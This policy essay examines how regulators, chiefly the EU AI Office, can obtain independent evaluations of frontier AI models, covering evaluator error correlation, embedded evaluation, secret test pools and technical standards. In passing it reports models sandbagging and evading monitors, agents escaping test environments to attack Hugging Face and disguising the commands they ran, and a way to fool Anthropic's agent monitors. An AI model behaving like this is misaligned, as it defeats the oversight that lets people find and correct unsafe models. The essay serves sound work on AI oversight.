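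An honest AI evaluator can still be wrong because its test is poor. An official who reruns the test on 8 of the 40 hospital networks with the same settings will probably catch an evaluator that invented its scores, but will also confirm an honest score that badly understates the danger.

The bonus for accuracy could even do harm in AI evaluation. In Gujarat, an auditor's reading was probably closer to the truth when it was closer to the back-check. An AI evaluator paid on the same basis would earn most by using the same harness, settings and grader as the official who checks its work. After a few years, the evaluators and the regulator would agree closely but miss the same problems.

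To vet an evaluator, a regulator needs test cases where it already knows the answer. It could train a flaw, such as a tendency to lie about deleted patient records, into some copies of an openly available model, mix them with copies that lack the flaw, and ask evaluators to find the flawed ones. If an evaluator found 16 of 20 flawed copies, that would suggest a detection rate of about 80%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

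The same exercise would measure instrument independence if it included the developer's test. Suppose the developer's test and the evaluator's test each miss 4 of the 20 flawed copies. If their misses were unrelated, both tests would miss an average of 0.8 copies in common (4 × 4/20), and the chance of their missing exactly the same four would be 1 in 4,845. If they did miss the same four, some of the overlap might only mean that those flaws were hard to find, but the regulator would still learn that the second test adds little to the first.

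Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise naturally in training, and the regulator can plant only the kinds it has thought of. The regulator would also have to change the exercise often, or evaluators would learn to pass it.

### Too few people to choose from

Strict rules on ties to AI developers would exclude many of the people who know most about testing advanced models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that it takes no money from leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has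 always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating models.

Skill matters, but a less skilled evaluator can add more if its errors differ from the developer's. In the earlier example, an expert evaluator whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the developer's missed 12 of the 20 flawed models that reached it. An evaluator whose errors were unrelated to the developer's could miss half of all flawed models and still miss only 10 of those 20. The expert would be the better choice only if the other evaluator missed more than 60% of flawed models.

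A rule about past employers doesn't guarantee that evaluators' errors will be unrelated to the developer's. Less skilled evaluators will tend to miss the hardest flaws, which are often the ones the developer missed too. They may also rely more on ready-made tools, because they can't build their own. A regulator that excluded everyone with industry experience could end up with less skilled evaluators whose mistakes overlapped with the developer's just as much.

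Random assignment also works less well when the pool of evaluators is small. If only three organisations can test for biological weapons risks, each will audit a given developer about one time in three, and their staff will still know that the developer may be their next employer. Paying evaluators centrally does not remove that conflict of interest, so the proposed 12-month ban on joining a developer becomes more important. However, some good researchers will not take a temporary appointment that closes off most of the industry for a year afterwards.

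Regulators could reduce the conflict by dividing up the work. Bak-Coleman mentions a rule at two American heart associations that lets experts with ties to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. In the hospital test, someone who had recently left the developer could similarly advise the team on elicitation but have no say in the conclusions. People with no history at the company could write the threat model, where not knowing the developer's usual practices is least likely to hurt.

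## Regulators' own tests, model access and secret test sets

A regulator can also write its own test and run it on the model. If the developer neither built nor saw the test, it is less likely to share the developer's blind spots, and the developer cannot have adjusted the model to pass it. The European Union has given itself broad legal powers to do this, but it has few people to use them, and running a test on a company's model tends to reveal the test to the company.

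### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer complies with the AI Act, but only if the information it has requested is insufficient. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk, even if the developer's paperwork is in order. In the hospital case, the office could use this power to try phishing emails or to carry out the 400 runs that it probably could not order through a request for information.

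The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. They took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and keep the broad access terms of the March draft. The Commission can request the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the hosting infrastructure and any access the developer gives its own employees. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state mid-conversation. The Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do, where the integrity or secrecy of the test requires it.

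The regulator can also set a minimum speed in its decision requesting access. This matters because the 400 runs could need up to 80,000 commands, which would take more than a month at 100 commands an hour.

Uuk had asked the Commission to state that its access covers the model both with and without safeguards, to match the length of an evaluation to the risk, and to publish a summary of its findings. The adopted text includes none of these changes to the draft. The Commission could still argue for access to a version without safeguards, because the regulation forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and a model that refuses to attack the practice networks would impede this evaluation. The adopted text does fix one weakness in the rules on independence by requiring experts to declare their interests.

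### Who would do the testing

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit with these powers had 36 staff. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months to test whether models try to undermine the systems that keep them or their successors under control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If all 36 staff in the unit worked only on evaluations of this size, they could finish 18 a year, each covering one kind of risk at one company.

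The Commission can get the office outside help by keeping a standing list of experts, appointing members of the Act's scientific panel directly, or hiring contractors through public procurement.

Contractors would ease the staff shortage, but they may not bring new tests. A firm that tested a model for its developer could later use the same scenarios, harness and grader for the AI Office. The regulation covers an expert's ties to developers but not whether a developer has already seen the expert's test. The office could check this before signing a contract, and could write the threat model in-house. It could also forbid contractors to reuse the new test items elsewhere. The regulation requires experts to protect sensitive information they receive through their appointment, but it may not clearly cover items they write themselves.

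Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience but depends on developers' cooperation. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes clear that the institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

### What deeper access reveals

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models by sending them questions over the internet and reading the answers. With only this access, they often can't tell a weak model from one that is deliberately underperforming, or "sandbagging". Uuk notes that METR acknowledged its preliminary test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

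Seeing a model's reasoning makes its misbehaviour easier to catch. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the research organisation GovAI, cites a METR study of AI monitors that look for misbehaviour by AI agents. On average, the monitors caught 80% of it when they could read the agents' reasoning and 52% when they couldn't. This advantage may shrink. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted to underperform, could evade even monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

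Snapshots saved during training can show how a tendency developed. In one stage of o3's training, the rate at which the model voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Signs that a model is secretly working against its developer can also appear during training and then disappear because the model stops writing such thoughts down, so an evaluator who has only the final version may see nothing wrong. If a developer tested ten snapshots and released the one that passed, an evaluator with access to the others could examine why they failed.

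Other faults are in the company's systems, and questioning the model would not reveal them. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors would probably never check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

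OpenAI had reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal traffic, but its monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which models escaped in July to attack Hugging Face. An official who read that figure in a report would have had little reason to doubt it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

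However, working inside a company doesn't guarantee good evidence. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the incident from OpenAI's offices. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used tricks to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they actually ran. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

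### Embedded evaluation

These visits were early versions of embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to allow it. On 27 November the European Commission announced that the AI Office would hold an online workshop on it in January 2027. The office wants advice on evaluators' qualifications, how much access they should have and for how long, and when a developer may redact or delay their findings. It also asks whether a regulator should grade the evaluators.

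Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be present continuously, because a company's monitoring changes along with its models and tools. Evaluators would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what it prevents those agents from doing, and whether its models stay aligned with their developers' intentions throughout training. They would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter and take serious unresolved problems to the board.

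The AI Evaluator Forum focuses on how a company might obstruct outside evaluators. It wants evaluators to be able to talk to staff one-on-one, communicate directly with the board, and disclose what access they had. They would also need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after a critical report.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. For the danger that a model subverts its developer, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

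- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
- The developer would detect reasoning about it.

Apollo wrote this list, so a developer can't avoid an awkward subject by making no claim about it. With other dangers, the developer may get to choose which claims to make. In the hospital case, it might claim that its model cannot take over a network, and an evaluator could confirm this without looking at phishing.

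### Whose instrument does an embedded evaluator use?

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an embedded evaluator can bring new tests. METR devised its own attacks on monitors that Anthropic had built, and several worked. An evaluator who only reran the company's tests would have learned much less. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model with a strong tendency to seek rewards. It was very willing to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic's automated alignment tests had not detected severe misalignment.

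At OpenAI, the investigators relied more on the company. They worked from datasets that OpenAI had compiled and had to ask how it had compiled them. They also requested a more comprehensive set of transcripts to make up for limitations in the first set.

Spending months inside a company could also change how evaluators think, because they would use its software, talk to its researchers and learn which problems it considers solved. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, says outside assessments can confirm developers' claims and add methodological independence, but these two aims require different tests.

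In the earlier example, the developer and an outside evaluator each missed 20% of flawed models, and with unrelated errors only 4 in 100 passed both tests. Now suppose that an embedded evaluator misses only 10% of flawed models, but has absorbed enough of the developer's methods for their errors to have a correlation of 0.5. When two tests have different miss rates, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes:

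P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This gives 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08, so 8 flawed models pass both tests. The embedded evaluator is the better tester but lets through twice as many as the outsider. It would let through fewer only if the correlation were below about 0.17.

The comparison applies only to flaws that both evaluators could find, and no outsider would have found the setting that defeated Anthropic's monitors. A regulator could therefore have embedded evaluators mainly examine the company's systems and training, and leave tests of the finished model to people who have never worked there. Embedded evaluators could also write their threat model and pass marks before they arrive, and use what they learn inside to improve elicitation. The AI Office's workshop may discuss rotating individual evaluators. Rotation would bring in fresh assumptions, but each newcomer would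 need time to learn the systems.

### Objections from developers

Evaluators who work in a developer's offices may learn trade secrets, even just by overhearing a conversation. Charnock and colleagues say companies can limit this risk by restricting what evaluators see, giving them company laptops and keeping them away from unrelated work. They point out that the European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable rooms at the banks they inspect, with read-only access to the systems. Remote testing also carries a security risk, because developers often have to send login details over the internet. An evaluator under a strict enough ban on joining a competitor afterwards could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join one.

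Requiring evaluators to use a company laptop is a good way to protect trade secrets, but it makes secret tests harder to keep secret, because evaluators may have to put the tests on that laptop.

Developers may also fear that embedded evaluation will damage their reputation or legal position. A US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could likewise order a developer to hand over an evaluator's notes. As long as embedded evaluation is voluntary, only companies that allow it take this risk, which is an argument for making it compulsory. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of the risk, because the purpose of evaluation is to find problems. They suggest redacting sensitive details and letting the developer publish a response.

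They also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. Such contracts would be a mistake if regulators or the public are to rely on the reports, because the least favorable ones might never appear. New York City's published hiring audits may already be biased in this way. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow only time-limited redactions, to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI gives Apollo the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

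On-site evaluation can also be expensive and slow. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and running the AI models that helped them cost roughly $400,000. The developer must also supply staff time, workspaces and supervision. The burden is probably greater for evaluators, relative to their size, because few organisations can do the work and it takes people away from other tests.

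Tests of training snapshots can run while training continues, so they need not delay a release. Incidents also cause delays. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had temporarily slowed its model development and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Charnock and colleagues conclude that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. They may well be right, but there have been too few pilots to show how many incidents embedded evaluators would prevent.

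### Secret and random tests

Suppose a model tends to lie about its mistakes, and its developer can either remove the tendency for €600,000 or train the model to be honest in particular test scenarios for €10,000 each (these figures are invented). If the regulator always uses the same ten scenarios and the developer knows them, training for them costs only €100,000, and the model passes but still tends to lie elsewhere. If the regulator instead draws ten scenarios at random from a secret pool, the developer has to prepare for every scenario that could plausibly be in it. With thousands of possibilities, removing the tendency is cheaper. Truong and colleagues (2026) analyse secret testing as a game in which choosing tasks at random aligns incentives, but leaks weaken this effect.

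Leakage can do little harm at first and then a lot. If the pool contains 40 scenarios and each test shows the developer the ten it uses, the developer will have seen about 30 scenarios after five tests. If it trains its next model on those, a new draw has less than a 4% chance of containing only familiar scenarios. That chance rises to 30% after eight tests, when the developer will have seen about 36 scenarios, and to 75% after 13 tests, when it will have seen about 39. Special training for the whole pool would cost €400,000, still less than removing the tendency. A regulator that waits for suspiciously good results before it replaces the pool will probably wait too long.

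The developer can see the test scenarios without stealing them, because the model usually runs on the developer's computers and the tester's messages pass through them. The Commission must also state the purpose of and reasons for its access request, which is likely to reveal the subject of the test.

Switching off the logs helps, but officials can't easily confirm that a company has switched off all of them. Switching them off also conflicts with ordinary security practice. Charnock and colleagues recommend logging what evaluators do, so that the developer can detect unintended access. As a compromise, a third party could hold the log and open it only if someone suspected a breach.

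A regulator would best keep its test set secret by running a copy of the model on its own computers. The regulation lets the Commission request access to the weights but does not expressly allow it to take a copy away. A government server holding several companies' best models would also be an obvious target for spies.

Regulators can also leak a test through the AI models that write and grade it. UK AISI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its auditor for tests of Claude models. If the AI Office did the same through Anthropic's ordinary service, its secret scenarios would pass through Anthropic's servers even if the model being tested ran elsewhere. The office could instead run an openly available model on its own computers, although that model might be a weaker auditor.

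A cheaper approach is to treat every test as exposed once it has run and write a new one each time. The office could have an auditor model write and run 1,000 scenarios, then draw ten at random for experts to grade by hand. Even if the developer saw all 1,000 in advance, training specifically for them would cost €10 million. The protection would be weaker if the scenarios were similar, because training on a few might cover the rest.

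Keeping scenarios secret doesn't correct faults in a test harness or marking guide that the office shares with the developer. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding bugs in the test, which is a reason to publish the procedures and keep only the test items secret. The American government has kept much more than the test items secret. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that officials had not disclosed even the metrics they would use.

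A secret test might not stay secret if the European Commission uses it to justify a fine. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the developer can ask to see redacted versions of the documents mentioned in them. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's file without redactions, though perhaps only on its premises, and they are not allowed to pass on the contents. The regulation excludes the Commission's internal documents from the right of access, which might protect test items that its own staff wrote. But the Commission may still have to reveal some of them to prove its case.

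The developer should have some way to challenge the test, because a company that faces a large fine has a strong reason to look for errors in it. To keep its pool of test scenarios secret, the office could use the pool only to detect a problem, then write new scenarios about the same problem to use as evidence. It would have to expose only the new scenarios.

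## Technical standards for evaluation

A company that disputes a regulator's test result will want to know what counts as a sound test, and the AI Act gives only a brief standard. Article 55(1)(a) requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

A standardised test lets an official compare developers' scores and fine anyone who skipped it. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, says that common evaluations would also lower costs for companies that operate in several countries and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. But a fault in the shared test affects every developer at once.

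### What the wording lets a regulator reject

The Act defines neither "standardised" nor "state of the art", and the two can conflict. A method becomes standardised after many people have agreed on it, and by then researchers may have found a better one.

German courts have long experience with the phrase "state of the art". In a 1978 case about the Kalkar nuclear reactor, Germany's constitutional court distinguished it from "generally accepted" technical rules, which a company can meet by doing what most practitioners do. A law that requires the state of the art sets a higher standard: the front line of technical development, even if most practitioners have not caught up. EU courts need not follow this reading, but the EU's Code of Practice similarly places the state of the art beyond best practice, which it defines by what developers accept.

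On this reading, the AI Office could reject a hospital test that allows one attempt per network when the best testers allow ten, even if every other developer also allows one. It could also reject a benchmark whose answers have leaked, or an AI grader that nobody has compared with human graders.

The phrase "state of the art" is less useful when the whole field shares a blind spot. If no one has a good test of phishing against hospital staff, a developer without one has not fallen behind the state of the art. The office would then have to rely on the separate duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and reduce systemic risks.

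A formal European standard would also shift the burden of proof. Under Article 55(2), a developer that follows a harmonised standard (one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. This makes compliance easier to prove, but an official who thinks the test is inadequate has to argue against the standard itself. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a flawed standard, the Commission can withdraw its legal effect.

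### Fixing a test or fixing a procedure

A standard can specify either a particular test or a procedure that leaves the choice of test open. A standard that specifies the test might require every developer to use the same 40 practice networks and the same harness, with ten attempts per network and a pass mark of 20. One that specifies a procedure might require developers to check their graders against people, report their margins of error, and run at least one additional test whose threat model, items and grader come from people who had no part in the first test.

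Suppose that six developers are subject to the standard, and that a year after its adoption, criminals start using AI models to write emails that trick nurses into giving up their passwords. (The case is invented.)

If the standard prescribes a specific test, all six developers have passed it without testing for phishing. A committee must then write new items, agree on a pass mark and publish a revision. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a new standard usually takes about three years, though a revision may be quicker. Until the revision takes effect, all six developers can truthfully say they comply. After that, all six must test for phishing, and officials can compare the results.

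If the standard fixes the test procedure, it is less likely that any developer has tested for phishing. If there are six developers and anyone who writes a test has a 20% chance of thinking of phishing, a single common test has a 20% chance of covering it. With six separately written tests, the chance that at least one covers it is 1 − 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or 74%. The common test covers all of the developers or none, so on average a fifth of them are covered either way. But with separate tests, the regulator will probably get a warning from at least one developer that it can pass on to the others.

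This advantage disappears if developers don't have to report what the separate test found, or if the tests are less separate than they look. If all six developers hire the same evaluator, or evaluators who have the same auditor model write their scenarios, the chance falls back towards 20%. A procedure is also harder to enforce. An official can easily check whether a developer ran the 40 networks, but needs expertise to judge whether a separate test was any good, and a developer could commission an easy one.

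Car regulators have experience of both approaches. For years they measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, using a fixed driving pattern that every manufacturer knew. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the test and clean their exhaust properly only during it. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments and measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the legal limit. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed these emissions. European officials had been working on a road test since 2011, but it did not apply to new models until September 2017. They kept a laboratory test too, which makes cars easier to compare.

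### Existing standards and guidance

AI evaluation has no equivalent of the fixed driving pattern yet. Most existing documents fix procedures, and few of them bind anyone.

The most international guidance is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. It builds on AI 800-2, a draft from the American government's testing centre. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced that draft in January.

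| Document | Who wrote it | Does it bind? | Origin of tests | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network guidance (July 2026) | NAAIMES | No | Existing tests, including public benchmarks | The same for every model; evaluators check AI graders against people |
| AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026) | American testing centre at NIST | No | Benchmarks that suit the evaluator's stated objective | Evaluators document the scoring settings |
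| European harmonised standards (in preparation) | CEN and CENELEC | Voluntary, but following them creates a presumption of compliance | Nothing yet for Article 55 | Nothing yet for Article 55 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Joint committee of ISO and IEC | Only through a contract or another law | The company defines its own | The company decides |
| GB/T 45654 (2025) | China's national cybersecurity standards committee | Formally voluntary, but important for registration | The provider writes questions on 31 listed risks | People, keyword filters and classifier models |

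The network wrote its guidance for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It does not cover building new tests or testing for bad tendencies such as deception. Evaluators are to begin by surveying public benchmarks, many of which are included in testing software such as Inspect. *Bench-2-CoP* showed that the best-known public benchmarks can leave out whole dangers, so an evaluator could follow the guidance carefully and still miss them.

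Much of the advice would improve the hospital test. Evaluators should account for the number of attempts, keep full logs of both the target model and the grader, and report their uncertainty. They should tune their prompts on 70% to 80% of the items and keep 20% to 30% for the final score. With 40 networks, an evaluator might use 3 for early exploration and 28 for tuning, which leaves 9 for the result. If the model breaks into 5 of the 9, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 86%, which is little help in judging whether it would reach a pass mark of 50%. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a small test needs a different split or more items.

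Other parts of the guidance could make evaluators' errors more alike. Under the guidance, evaluators should always use the same graders and scoring criteria for the models they compare. This makes comparisons fair, but the graders' blind spots then affect every score. The guidance also suggests using several AI judges, but doesn't say that they should come from different companies or make different mistakes.

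Evaluators should also compare their early results with developers' published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This is a good way to discover that a cloud provider is running a degraded copy of the model. But evaluators who follow this advice will mainly check the scores that disagree. The network could fix this by asking them to examine a few matching results just as closely.

Ten members support the guidance, but much of it comes from a single source. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names AI 800-2 as the most notable publication it builds on. The network reached a preliminary consensus at a meeting in December 2025. NIST later noted that this consensus reflected many of the American centre's own efforts, including the AI 800-2 draft, and said the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The draft also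 reflects the centre's work with leading American AI organisations. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weak evidence that either is complete.

AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. One response to it, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, shows how a fault in a common test can lead everyone who uses it to the same wrong conclusion. The comment draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. One of the benchmarks, a customer service test called τ-bench, had errors in its answer key, so agents that solved a task correctly and were confident about it lost marks and looked overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

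The researchers want NIST to recommend running each task several times (they use five runs) and varying its wording. These procedures would work with any benchmark. They would reveal an agent that succeeds only sometimes, but not an error in the answer key, because the key stays the same in every run.

NIST has also moved towards tests that organisations design for themselves. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for building a customised assessment, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts with "one-size-fits-all tests". Another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how much a model improves people's ability to carry out a task ("uplift") and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) An uplift study of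 the hospital case would compare criminals' success with and without the model, which could reveal help that the 40 networks don't measure.

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, are writing standards for the AI Act through a joint committee. The Commission's original 2023 request covers high-risk systems such as hiring software, not the most advanced general-purpose models. The first draft standard to reach public consultation, in October 2025, concerns a company's quality management, so it too is about procedure. No harmonised standard for Article 55 appears to exist yet.

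For now, the Code of Practice stands in for technical standards. Its signatories' evaluations must have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Reproducibility is the easiest to prove, because a developer can let someone else rerun the test. But a test that misses a problem will miss it again when rerun, so the AI Office would learn more by concentrating on internal and external validity.

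ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages AI, and auditors can certify a company against it. The company must define and document how it tests its systems, but the standard doesn't specify which tests to use. ISO/IEC 17025, a much older standard for testing laboratories of all kinds, may be a better model for evaluators. It requires laboratories to validate their methods, estimate their measurement uncertainty and, where possible, compare their results with other laboratories'. They can also check a result by repeating the test with a different method, but the standard doesn't require this.

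China's GB/T 45654, in force since November 2025, comes closest to prescribing a specific test. It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public. The standard is only recommended, as "GB/T" indicates, but these companies have good reason to follow it because they may have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. It lists 31 risks, mostly about what a model writes, such as content that threatens state security, discriminates or infringes someone's rights. Under the 2024 technical document it was based on, each provider builds its own bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of the answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions must be acceptable, and providers check samples using human reviewers, keyword filters and classifier models.

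Chinese providers write their own questions and use different kinds of grader, so they are less likely to miss the same bad answers than if they all used one official question bank. But they all work from the same list of 31 risks, and a question bank on those risks would not show whether a model can break into a hospital network.

None of these documents appears to require an independently written test. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, protects an evaluator's freedom to write one but doesn't require it.

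### Whose expertise counts

People often talk about AI evaluations as if they were already standards. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that this gives the companies that design evaluations an authority they haven't earned.

NIST defines a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognised professional body. In most fields, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. In AI, companies and researchers publish evaluations without any such agreement, and policymakers then treat those evaluations as the standard. A company that writes a test of child safety or election misinformation can present itself as an expert on those subjects. Authority moves from regulators to evaluators, and from specialists in civil rights, privacy or consumer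 protection to specialists in AI.

In the hospital case, setting the pass mark at 20 out of 40 was a decision about how much extra risk hospitals should accept, though it looks like a technical setting. The developer's staff made that decision without asking any hospital.

Abdu and Jacobs also argue that companies can use talk of standards to delay regulation. They quote testimony to the US Senate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who compared AI with aircraft and cars, said that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy", and called for funding for measurement. They read his testimony as a case for postponing regulation that puts the industry's technical expertise at the centre. But his description of the science could be accurate even if it was convenient for Anthropic. In their essay, Abdu and Jacobs analyse how companies and officials talk, but don't measure how often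 that talk changed a law.

They propose that policymakers agree on standards first, then on evaluations, and ensure that the public interest is represented in the writing of both. They don't expect this to solve everything, since large companies have also influenced traditional standards bodies, for example by pushing for complicated standards that smaller rivals struggle to meet.

NIST's consultation on AI 800-2 gave outsiders some say. The Princeton researchers responded, as did civil rights groups in *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). However, commenting gives outsiders much less influence than a vote would, and NIST said that its centre did not plan to publish the feedback, so critics will find it hard to tell whose comments changed the text.

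### Who should write the tests

The main argument for letting developers write tests is that they know their models best. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues accept in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that developers have a conflict of interest, but point out that much of the necessary expertise and data is in the private sector. Some methods, such as finding by trial and error how to get the best performance from a model, also require extensive access to it. A public committee that excluded developers would probably write a weaker test of a model's hacking ability.

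Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements:

- Government institutes write the tests themselves. They can use classified information and are independent of developers, but the work is expensive and doesn't help other test writers to develop.
- Institutes write tests jointly with contractors, which adds specialist knowledge but takes coordination.
- Institutes or companies fund outsiders to write tests on their own. This encourages experiments and replication, at the cost of weaker quality control.
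- Developers write the tests, which is cheap and draws on the most expertise, but has the strongest conflict of interest.

One proposal is to choose who writes a test in two steps, first identifying who is capable of writing it and then who among them is most suitable. The criteria include the skills and secret information the test needs, its urgency, how much access to the model it requires, and its cost. The more important it is to prevent a particular harm, the more the writer's incentives matter, and the stronger the case for having a publicly accountable body write the test.

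These arrangements can overlap. In October the data company Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the American testing centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark should help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The agencies gain a test they might have struggled to write alone. But if it becomes their usual test, Scale's choices will help define what they count as a chemical risk, the kind of shift Abdu and Jacobs describe. Scale also has a tie to a developer, since Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025.

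Thurnherr and colleagues sort whole evaluations, but a regulator could apply the same criteria to each part of an instrument. In the hospital case, the developer could supply the elicitation methods, because it knows how to get the most out of its model, and outsiders can check whether the methods work. Hospital security staff and police who investigate ransom gangs are better placed to write the threat model and much more likely to think of the nurse's password. A public body should set the pass mark, because the developer gains from a lenient one and patients bear the risk.

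If one government institute wrote all the threat models, its blind spots would spread to every developer, just as a company's would. Grants to several groups would produce more varied tests, though some would be poor. A regulator could keep one common test for comparing models and use grants to fund independently developed tests, where variety matters more than comparable scores.
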